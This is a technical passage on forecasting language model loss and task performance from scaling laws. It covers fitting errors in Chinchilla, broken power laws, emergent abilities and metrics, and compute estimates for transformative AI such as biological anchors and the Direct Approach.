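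Hoffmann's fit had errors too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the Chinchilla formula with its published constants fitted them poorly. The fitting program had stopped too early. The published confidence intervals were also too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably did fewer than 500.

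Rounding also biased the published formula. The exponent β, printed as 0.28, could be anything from 0.275 to 0.285. At 1.4 trillion tokens, with B unchanged, this range moves the predicted loss by about 0.02 nats in either direction, or about 1 percent. When Besiroglu and colleagues redid the fit properly, it agreed with two other methods that Hoffmann's team used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* likewise finds that the advice on dividing compute between model size and data holds up well. That advice depends on the balance between two terms in the formula, so it can be right even if the predicted loss is wrong.

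Errors in individual runs also affect the forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calculates this effect for a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes. Suppose a forecaster fits five runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before. If the largest run's measured loss is 1 percent too high, the forecast for 100 times that run's compute is also 1 percent too high, and the forecast for 10,000 times its compute is 1.4 percent too high. If the smallest run's loss is 1 percent too high instead, these forecasts are 0.6 and 1 percent too low. Such errors are realistic, since *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* reports that different random starting points can change a language model's loss by up to 4 percent. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that estimating the irreducible loss from the same runs adds more uncertainty.

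Mlodozeniec and Frei show how large the combined uncertainty can be. They took four sets of training runs, including Delphi's and the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each in the standard way. They then searched for other values of the five constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. When these fits were extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the highest estimate of the compute needed to reach a given loss was 14 to 146 times the lowest, depending on the set of runs. If the compute of the largest training runs grew fourfold every year, the estimated dates for reaching that loss would differ by about two to three and a half years.

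Part of this spread comes from the standard fitting program, which often fails to find the best constants. A better search narrows the spread but may not eliminate it. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei proved that two fits were within 1 percent of the best possible score, yet the fits' estimates of the required compute differed by a factor of 75.

This is compatible with Delphi's accurate forecast at the same distance, 300 times the compute, for two reasons. Loss curves are so flat at large scale that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. And one accurate forecast shows that the forecaster chose a good curve, even if other curves also fit the runs.

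More varied runs can rule out some of the alternatives. *Skaling* (2026) fits the Chinchilla formula to a full grid of model sizes and token counts, and then to a sparser, L-shaped subset of it. The error on the most distant test runs is four times as large when the formula is fitted to the subset. When fitted to the same subset, a formula that lets the effects of size and data interact has less than a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error on those runs. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) covers more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that many omit fitting details that could change their conclusions.

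### Breaks in the line

Every fit so far assumes that loss keeps following the same smooth formula. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) allows the slope to change. With one break, its formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the amount of data, compute or another resource, and a is the floor. The part above the floor falls with exponent c₀ well below the break at x = d, and with exponent c₀ + c₁ well above it. The constant f sets how gradually the exponent changes.

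A sharp break can be invisible until shortly before it happens. If the exponent falls from 0.3 to 0.15 with f = 0.2, the curve at a tenth of the break point differs from an unbroken power law by less than one part in a million. At 100 times the break point, the reducible loss is twice what the unbroken law predicts. With a more gradual break, f = 1, the difference at a tenth of the break point would be 1.4 percent, which careful measurements might detect.

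*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* finds that its formula extrapolates considerably better than earlier ones across a large collection of tasks. The most dramatic breaks it describes are in arithmetic, where performance improves suddenly after a long delay, and in double descent, where error rises before falling again. These cases are weaker evidence about average loss on text, because that loss combines a very large number of different predictions.

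Average loss has at least one break, early in training. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found that the loss of language models falls quickly at first and then abruptly starts to fall more slowly. On logarithmic axes, the curve looks like two straight lines with different slopes. Larger models reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster after it. Extending the first line would produce a forecast of loss that is far too low.

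Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to zero-sum learning, in which changes that improve predictions on some examples increasingly worsen them on others. Independent modes would not interfere with one another. Because the slowdown comes early, it poses little danger to forecasts based on the final losses of well-trained models, but it shows that a straight stretch of a real loss curve can end without much warning.

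### Conditions for a reliable forecast

The forecasts that were accurate over large extrapolations were all for models trained with the same recipe as the runs used to make the forecasts. A recipe can change settings between runs if the same rule determines them for small and large models. Delphi's rule, for example, changes the learning rate with the length of training. The rule also has to keep the settings close to their best values. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that none of its formulas could predict the loss of poorly tuned large models as accurately as a scaling law predicts the loss of well-tuned ones.

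The training data has to come from the same distribution, and the test text has to stay the same. If developers expect to repeat data or change the mixture, their small runs have to include those changes, or the forecast will be for a model they will not train.

Even under these conditions, published results support extrapolating loss only a limited distance. Reported errors are well below 1 percent at 113 and 300 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The GPT-4 extrapolation, over a factor of 10,000, is encouraging but was reported without a numerical error. If compute grows fourfold per year, a factor of 300 would cover about four years.

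Few recipes are likely to last that long at a leading company. The slope of OpenAI's frontier series changed in early 2026, and curves from an older recipe, whether within-run or across-run, could not have shown that a new one would do better. A developer can therefore forecast the loss of its next large run much more reliably than an outsider can forecast the lowest loss any company will reach by a given year. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that small errors in loss can become large errors in accuracy just as a model begins to master a task, which adds a further problem for an outsider trying to predict test scores.

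## From loss to performance on tasks

Suppose a model succeeds at a task, such as writing a short program, only if it produces 50 correct tokens in a row. If its loss is 0.05 nats on each of these tokens, it gives each correct token a probability of e^(−0.05), or about 95 percent. Its probability of producing all 50 is e^(−0.05 × 50) = e^(−2.5), or about 8 percent. If the loss on each token falls to 0.01, the probability of success rises to e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent.

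The average loss may hardly change. If one token in 10,000 of the test text is of this kind, the improvement lowers the average by 0.000004 nats. The small models that Luo and colleagues trained with different random seeds differed in loss by about 0.001 nats, 250 times as much. A model can also lower its average loss by getting better at predicting names, dates and page layouts, without getting any better at the task.

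Even the average loss on the right tokens does not determine the success rate. If every problem has a loss of 0.05 per token, the model solves 8 percent of them. If half the problems have a loss of 0 and the other half have a loss of 0.1, the average is still 0.05, but the model solves just over half. These figures also assume that the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A model that always picks the most likely token would solve every problem if each correct token had a probability of 95 percent.

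### One curve for models of every size

Average loss predicts many test scores well as long as the training text stays the same. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on one mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same tokenizer and architecture. They plotted the models' scores on 12 tests against their training loss. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on the same curves, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one trained briefly if they had the same loss.

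On eight of the tests, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On these, all three models stayed at chance level until their loss reached about 2.2 nats, then began to improve. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the difference. Like MMLU and C-Eval, RACE, one of the eight easier tests, consists of multiple-choice exam questions, but it supplies an article that contains the answers.

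The flat part of these curves is the main problem for a forecaster. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them scored close to chance on the four hard tests. Someone with only those 28 models could have extrapolated the loss to 2.2 and below, but could not have known that scores would start to rise there. The 2.2 threshold also does not carry over to models with a different tokenizer or training text. Du and colleagues add that further thresholds at lower losses are not guaranteed.

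They also explain why the relationship is not guaranteed. The loss on a particular answer can differ from the training loss, which averages over documents with very different losses. If the training text contains nothing similar to the question, the loss on the answer also depends on how well the model generalises.

Two papers from 2026 support the idea that task performance follows a single curve against loss. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited dataset, fell on the same curve. For tests on which small models score close to zero, such as GSM8K, the paper measures performance by loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. *Small-Scale Experiments* finds that the relationship holds even under random changes of architecture if the composition of the training data is fixed. However, the curves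 differ greatly between tasks, and on some tasks a lower loss can mean a worse score.

Even among models trained on the same data, lower loss does not always mean better task performance. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and one with 256 narrow ones. The wide model had a significantly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varies only the penalty on large parameters, in five groups of otherwise identical models. Models with lower loss usually did better on tasks, but in three groups some did worse than models with higher loss. These differences are small compared with the effect of training a model ten times as large, but they matter more when a forecaster compares two leading models with similar losses.

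### From compute to loss to accuracy

If loss determines performance, a forecaster can predict the loss first and convert it into a score afterwards. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, turned this into a method with three steps. First, they fitted a scaling law that gives the loss L for a given amount of compute and a given ratio of training tokens to parameters. Second, they fitted a curve that gives the error rate on tasks for a given loss:

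Err(L) = ε − k e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ are fitted constants. The term k e^(−γL) is how far the model's error rate has fallen below ε, and each equal drop in loss multiplies this term by the same factor. Third, they chained the two curves to predict the error rate for any compute budget.

They tested the method on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The largest used 20 times as much compute as all the runs behind the forecast combined. For the version trained on the RedPajama dataset, the forecast of the average error rate over 17 tasks was off by 0.05 percent of the true value. Forecasts for single tasks were much worse, as the table shows for models trained on three datasets.

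| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

If the true error rate on HellaSwag is 30 percent, for example, a forecast that is off by 80 percent of that rate would be either 54 or 6 percent. A forecaster interested in one ability would gain little from knowing that the average was right.

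One reason averages are more predictable may be that errors on different tasks partly cancel. Another may be that tests measure overlapping abilities. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) cites a factor analysis of 29 models and 27 tasks in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) explained the variation in scores.

The method's second step is also more fragile than its first. To predict loss, Gadre and colleagues needed only models with up to 411 million parameters. To predict the error rate, they added a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which raised the compute needed about elevenfold. Without that model, the forecast for the RedPajama average is off by 10.64 percent instead of 0.05 percent. The choice of tasks also helped. From a set of 46 tasks, Gadre and colleagues picked the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters already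 scored ten percentage points above chance. They report that adding tasks near chance level, such as MMLU, does not invalidate their results. But they leave accurate forecasts for single tasks, and for models that do well on harder tests, to future work. They also leave out post-training, including any gains from reinforcement learning.

Forecasters can skip loss and predict benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a law of this kind and finds that accuracy on several popular benchmarks scales predictably. The law also covers different ratios of tokens to parameters and, for programming tasks, the chance of success when a model may try repeatedly. Using one fit avoids adding the errors of two, but forecasters still need models that can already do some of the task.

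### From falling loss to combined skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, connect loss to ability with a mathematical argument instead of a fitted curve. They ask why ten times as much training data visibly changes what a model can do when it barely changes the total loss. They argue that failures of understanding are part of the reducible loss, which a tenfold increase in data roughly halves.

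Their example is a sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Any reader knows that the councilmen feared violence, so the irreducible loss on a question about who "they" refers to is zero. A model that assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it reducible. Ambiguous pronouns are common in language, so a model that cannot resolve them will have extra loss in many places.

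Arora and Goyal assume that understanding any piece of text takes k skills, drawn at random from a very large set. Multiple-choice questions about each piece test whether the model has understood it. Their crucial assumption is that the model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its reducible loss on ordinary text.

If the average loss on the questions is δ per piece of text, and a total loss of at least ½ on a piece counts as a mistake, the model makes mistakes on at most a share 2δ of the pieces. Since the skills are assigned at random, these mistakes cannot be concentrated on too many skills. A theorem about random graphs then guarantees a certain success rate on most skills. Competence here is a success rate between 0 and 1, unlike the quanta of Michaud and colleagues, which a model either has or lacks.

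If more training halves the loss to δ/2 and the pieces of text are joined in random pairs, each double piece has an average loss of δ, so the share with mistakes is again at most 2δ. But a double piece involves 2k random skills, or k random pairs of skills, so the theorem now gives the same guarantee for pairs that it gave for single skills. After a tenfold increase in scale, the model therefore handles pairs of skills at least as well as the theory could guarantee for single skills at the start. After a hundredfold increase, the same is true of groups of four.

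This is a strong claim about generalisation. Ten thousand skills form about 400 trillion groups of four, roughly 300 times the number of tokens Chinchilla trained on. A model that can handle even a tenth of these groups must be combining skills it never saw together.

The theory has two weaknesses as a forecasting tool. First, it gives minimum success rates for most skills or combinations of skills without identifying which ones. Second, the loss that halves is an average over all text. Arora and Goyal divide language into clusters such as news, science and code, and concede that they cannot predict how fast the loss falls within each one. The average could fall mostly because of everyday text while the loss on advanced mathematics stays the same. The theory also assumes that performance on test questions follows the average loss, which excludes cases like the 50-token task, whose tokens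 are too rare to affect the average.

### Tasks that do not follow the loss

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data by how performance changes as the loss falls. Only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly enough to follow a straight line after a simple transformation such as exponentiating the loss. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

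Their results do not contradict Gadre and colleagues' accurate prediction of the average across 17 selected tasks. But selecting tasks that small models can already do doesn't guarantee a smooth curve for each one. Lourie and colleagues classify the curve for Commonsense QA, one of the 17, as changing direction.

They also found that the curve depends on details a forecaster might consider harmless, such as which text is used to measure the loss. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama follow the same curve when the loss is measured on web text. When it is measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seem to do much better at any given loss, presumably because they are bad at predicting code for reasons unrelated to HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the text used to measure the loss reverses which training data looks better.

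The trend on a task can also depend on the experimental setup. Gadre and colleagues and a second team tested ten of the same tasks, with some of the same training data. Lourie and colleagues show that the two teams' trends clearly differed on three of them. Performance on Commonsense QA changed direction in one set of results but followed a clean line in the other, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second team's results because those models covered too narrow a range of losses.

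The BoolQ case suggests a more hopeful reading of the 39 percent. None of the models had more than 6.9 billion parameters, and most were far smaller. If they all guess on a hard test, their scores will show no trend, but one may well appear once larger models pass a threshold like the one Du and colleagues found. The figure also comes from a single collection of models and older tests, and it could be higher or lower for others. Forecasters still face the same problem, though, because the abilities most worth forecasting are usually the ones that current models lack.

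### Probability on the wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests have a further complication, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces step by step. Scoring starts with the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer among everything it could write. The evaluator then keeps only the listed answers and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The model gets a point if the correct answer has the highest probability.

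The loss on the correct answer depends only on the probability the model gives that answer, but the score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. For example, a model might give the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.4. If it splits the rest evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model gets the point. If one wrong answer gets 0.5, the model picks that answer and doesn't get the point, though its loss is the same.

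A model's loss on the correct answer can therefore fall while its score gets worse. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.30 to the correct answer and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 to the other three. A larger model might assign 0.40 to the correct answer but 0.50 to a tempting wrong one. The loss on the correct answer would then fall from 1.20 to 0.92 nats, but the score on the question would drop from 1 to 0.

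Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this reduces predictability, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly model results correlate with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when they used the log-probability of the correct answer. The share was about 40 percent after they rescaled the probability to the listed answers, and lower still when they used accuracy. The three measures ranked in the same order on most of the other benchmarks.

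Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such fluctuations do not cancel over a large number of questions, because a shift of probability between two wrong answers matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct one. The average probability of the wrong answers is therefore not enough to calculate accuracy. Gadre and colleagues' accurate predictions of average performance show that forecasts can sometimes succeed anyway. If the effect of the wrong answers changes steadily with scale, a fitted curve can account for it even if nobody understands it. But the effect may stop changing steadily outside the fitted range, which would make the forecast unreliable.

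The probabilities that models assign to wrong answers may also be predictable. They usually rise with compute along with the probability of the correct answer, as one would expect if larger models get better at identifying what kind of answer fits a question. But for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varies by several orders of magnitude, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone can extrapolate it for individual questions.

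### Are sudden abilities an artefact of the metric?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. It concludes that extrapolating the performance of smaller models cannot predict such abilities. If that were right, forecasting capability thresholds from a smooth loss curve would not work for emergent abilities.

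A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness comes from how researchers score answers. Their model is the calculation at the start of this section. If the loss per token falls smoothly, the probability of getting a whole sequence right stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, and the climb looks steeper for longer sequences.

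| Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 50 | Chance of 5 correct tokens | Chance of 50 correct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 9.1 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.10 | 4.8 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 78% | 8% |
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 95% | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from row to row. The chance of 50 correct tokens starts at one in 22,000, which would show up as zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

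*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested this on GPT-3 models, which researchers had credited with a sudden ability to do arithmetic. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance on longer answers jumped suddenly with model size when each answer was scored as right or wrong, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored better than chance. The pattern extends to BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, where more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives a point only if the correct option has the highest probability.

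Du and colleagues dispute that jumps in performance come from the choice of metric. They scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct answer, a continuous metric, and still found no improvement until the loss fell to about 2.2. They also tried the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used to make jumps disappear. It improved before the threshold, but only to the 0.75 that a model that knows nothing can achieve on four-way questions by giving each option a probability of a quarter. The early improvement may therefore reflect models becoming less confident in wrong answers.

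Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the mirage paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. For example, when researchers train the same model with different random seeds, some runs may acquire an ability while others do not.

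For many purposes it doesn't matter who is right, because people care about the all-or-nothing metric. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a customer who needs a correct sum can't use one that is nearly correct. A capability threshold stated as "solves 50 percent of these problems" is a point in the last column of the table, and a model crosses it at a definite time even if the other columns change smoothly.

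The mirage argument suggests a useful method for forecasters, which is to extrapolate the smooth quantity and convert it to a success rate at the end. OpenAI took a similar approach when it forecast GPT-4's coding ability by extrapolating the logarithm of the pass rate. The conversion magnifies errors, though. If a forecaster predicts a loss of 0.02 on the 50 tokens and is off by 0.01 in either direction, the true success rate could be 22 or 61 percent instead of 37. The calculation also assumes a single correct answer. A programming problem has many correct solutions, and the model's loss on one of them is only loosely related to its chance of finding any. On multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues later found that switching to the Brier score recovered little of the lost predictability, because the Brier score, like accuracy, depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the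 wrong answers.

### What averaging throws away

If average loss predicts task performance poorly because it mixes relevant and irrelevant tokens, a forecaster could weight the tokens differently. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) finds that models with the same average loss can differ in task performance. It assigns each token in the validation text a learned weight for each ability, so that the weighted loss predicts that ability better than the average loss does.

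In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues replaced formulas entirely with a small neural network. Their predictor, NeuNeu, has 19.5 million parameters and forecasts the accuracy of language models during training. Its inputs are a model's accuracy on a task so far and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens of text. They trained it on 144 published training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with results on 66 tasks.

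Hu and colleagues then gave NeuNeu the first 20 percent of each training run it had not seen and had it predict the rest. Its accuracy forecasts missed by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped logistic curve from average loss to accuracy, missed by 3.56 points, even though it was given the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two training runs would end with the better score 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the logistic curve. Its uncertainty estimates were also fairly good, with its 80 percent intervals containing the true accuracy 77.6 percent of the time.

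To find out where the gain came from, Hu and colleagues trained two reduced versions. One used only past accuracies, without any loss data, and achieved roughly 90 percent of the improvement over the logistic curve. Adding individual token probabilities provided the remaining 10 percent. The other version used past accuracies and the average probability. Including the average brought no benefit, and on HellaSwag it nearly doubled the error, from 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points.

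Averaging discards some information about future performance, but less than might be expected. Most of the gain came from tracking accuracy on the task itself. This is partly because the comparison was uneven, since NeuNeu was given the early results of each run and the logistic curve was not. Early results alone aren't enough, however, because an existing general-purpose predictor of learning curves was also given them and did only about as well as the logistic curve. NeuNeu had the advantage of being trained on thousands of accuracy curves from other language models.

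NeuNeu also kept its accuracy better on unfamiliar models and tasks. On the Pythia models and on a 7-billion-parameter model that is only partly a transformer, the logistic curve's errors were about four times as large as on runs similar to those used to fit it. When Hu and colleagues withheld 13 of the 66 tasks from NeuNeu's training, it predicted them better than logistic curves fitted to those same tasks.

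A predictor given the first fifth of a run extrapolates by a factor of five at most, whereas developers have extrapolated loss by factors of 100 or more. All 66 tasks are classification tasks, with a fixed set of possible answers, so the results may not apply to writing programs or proofs. NeuNeu's most useful input is a record of rising accuracy, which does not yet exist for an ability that every current model lacks.

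## Forecasts of AI milestones built on loss curves

Between 2020 and 2023, forecasters published three detailed estimates of how much compute advanced AI would need, all of which relied on scaling laws for loss. One extrapolated scores on existing tests, another assumed that an AI system would need about as much processing power as a human brain, and a third was based on the loss at which readers could no longer tell a model's writing from a person's. In each case, the forecasters used the scaling law to estimate the compute but had to set the capability threshold by other means.

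### Test scores extrapolated from loss

In 2020 OpenAI published results for GPT-3 and seven smaller models on tests in 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Finnveden (2020) used these results in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* to estimate how much more compute it would take to get nearly all the answers right.

OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed. The small models therefore did unusually well for their size, and plotting scores against size would have understated the benefit of larger models. Finnveden instead rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result, and plotted them against the logarithm of the loss. Scores in most categories improved along fairly straight lines at similar rates. Finnveden extended these lines and also fitted logistic curves, which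 level off near the top and seemed a more sensible guess.

Finnveden next converted loss into compute. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted one law for loss against compute and another for loss against model size and data. Past about a trillion parameters the two contradict each other, because the first predicts a lower loss for a given amount of compute than the second allows. Finnveden switched to the second law at that point and counted six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each training token.

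By this estimate, near-perfect scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing about $1 billion in 2020 prices. Finnveden thought that five or six orders of magnitude would more likely than not be enough. That would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, or perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion after five to ten years of better software and cheaper hardware. Finnveden expected a model with such scores to make customer service and routine assistant work easy to automate, but probably not most of the economy. This expectation rested on a judgement about what the tests measure, which cannot be derived from the curves.

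The method assumes that models with the same loss get the same scores regardless of size, as Du and colleagues later found for models trained on the same text. It also requires scores that have already begun to rise. Finnveden did not extrapolate one category, reasoning questions that people had written to fool language models, because only the largest GPT-3 model had started to do better than guessing.

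Google released PaLM in 2022, trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, which allowed a test of the forecast. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added its results to the graph. The average was exactly on the logistic trend, with some categories above their curves and others below. Finnveden considered this somewhat disappointing, because two years of better algorithms should have put PaLM above a trend based on GPT-3. Google had not published a comparable loss, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and data. The comparison therefore tests the whole forecast, from compute to scores, but only over an eightfold increase in compute.

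### How much data a brain-sized model needs

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra took the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. The report compares that computation with the computation needed to train an AI system in six ways, called "anchors". The table lists them with figures from Epoch AI's guide to the report.

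| Anchor | Assumption | Weight | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Uses a scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | All computing in one brain from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 | No |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 1,000 seconds | 15% | 10^32 | Yes |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 | Yes |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | Yes |
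| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 32 years | 20% | 10^37 | Yes |
| Evolution | All computing in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 | No |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Scaling laws therefore affect three-quarters of the forecast, which uses them only to estimate how much training data a model of a given size needs. Unlike Finnveden's method, the forecast does not treat any particular loss as human-level.

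Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, explains how training compute is calculated for the three anchors with a brain-sized model. Cotra assumes that such a model performs 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times the estimate for the brain, because artificial networks may be less efficient. At about 10 FLOP per parameter, the model has 10^15 parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Under the scaling law, training it takes H × 10^30 FLOP, where H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The horizon is less than a second for predicting the next token, but might be months for learning to manage a project. Cotra named the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty.

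In 2022 the Chinchilla results of Hoffmann and colleagues moved the two forecasts in opposite directions. Finnveden had estimated the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, so more efficient training brought that forecast forward. Cotra's forecast moved back because it depended on how much data a fixed number of parameters would need, and Hoffmann and colleagues recommended far more data per parameter. In a discussion of the PaLM results, Finnveden recalculated Cotra's estimate. A trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion examples instead of about 160 billion, and the data would grow in proportion to the number of parameters instead of as its 0.8 power. The median compute estimate rose about 300-fold.

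It is odd for a better training recipe to make human-level AI more expensive, since developers could still have trained a brain-sized model the old way. The higher figure is right only if human-level ability requires the extra data. A scaling law cannot show whether it does unless the loss needed for human-level ability is known.

### Loss as evidence of who wrote a text

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) tries to derive such a threshold from the loss itself, using a method that became known as the Direct Approach. In this method, a hypothetical reader sees a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it.

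An ideal reader knows how likely each token is if a person wrote the text and if the model did. Suppose a person would use a certain token next with probability 0.2 and the model with probability 0.1. If that token appears, the odds that a person wrote the text double, which is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of evidence. Other tokens favour the model. If a person did write the text, the average evidence per token is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the reducible loss.

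A reader who starts with even odds reaches odds of 100 to 1 after gathering ln 100, or about 4.6, nats of evidence. With a reducible loss of 0.01 nats per token, this takes about 460 tokens, a long paragraph or two. At 0.001 nats per token, it takes about 4,600 tokens, close to the length of a scientific paper. Barnett and Besiroglu use 99 percent confidence, which is nearly the same threshold. The essay *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* also derives this relation but uses odds of 10 to 1, which halves the number of tokens needed.

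Real readers notice only part of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a trained person needs a fixed multiple of the number of tokens an ideal reader would need. They call this multiple the slowdown and propose measuring it by having volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop once they are 90 percent sure who wrote it. Because they lacked such data, they averaged guesses from Epoch's staff, which ranged from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th.

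The table uses a slowdown of 50 and calculates compute from the Chinchilla formula with the best division between model size and data.

| Reducible loss (nats) | Tokens for an ideal reader | Tokens for a reader 50 times slower | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (about Chinchilla's) | 18 | 920 | 5 × 10^23 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 2,300 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 23,000 | 6 × 10^32 |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 230,000 | 2 × 10^39 |

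Each tenfold reduction in loss takes about 3 million times as much compute, and doubling the length of text at which a model passes for human takes about 90 times as much. The forecast is therefore extremely sensitive to its inputs. The range of guesses for the slowdown alone corresponds to more than nine orders of magnitude of compute. Guesses for the required length ran from about 3,000 to 142,000 tokens, which adds almost eleven more.

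The method also depends on the irreducible loss, which is the hardest part of the loss curve to measure. Rounding error in the Chinchilla formula alone could put the true entropy of text 0.02 nats below the fitted value. A model that seemed to be 0.001 nats from perfect would then be 0.021 nats away, and an ideal reader would need about 220 tokens, instead of 4,600, to tell its output from human text.

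Another problem is that developers measure loss on human text, while the reader often has to judge text from the model. The evidence per token is then the divergence in the opposite direction, which the loss does not determine. For example, a model might imitate people perfectly except that one token in 1,000 is gibberish that no person would write. Its reducible loss is only 0.001 nats, so the formula gives 4,600 tokens. But a reader of the model's own writing would reach the first gibberish token after 1,000 tokens on average and know immediately that no person wrote the text. The two divergences are nearly equal if the model's errors are small and spread over many tokens, but the formula fails if they are rare and glaring.

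### Does passing for human imply human ability?

The inference from loss to ability relies on the principle that "indistinguishability implies competence". The reasoning is that if a model did a task worse than people do, readers could recognise its output by its mistakes. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell apart from another grandmaster. Most games end sooner, so the program should play about as well as a grandmaster.

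The principle holds if the text gives no evidence of whether a human or the model wrote it, but it can fail at the thresholds the method uses. Suppose that a 5,000-token program works only if one particular token is right, and that a programmer gets that token right 99 percent of the time and the model 70 percent, with no other differences between their programs. A human-written program then gives an ideal reader only 0.31 nats of evidence on average, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 15 programs. Over the length of one program, the model would pass as human even though it fails 30 times as often.

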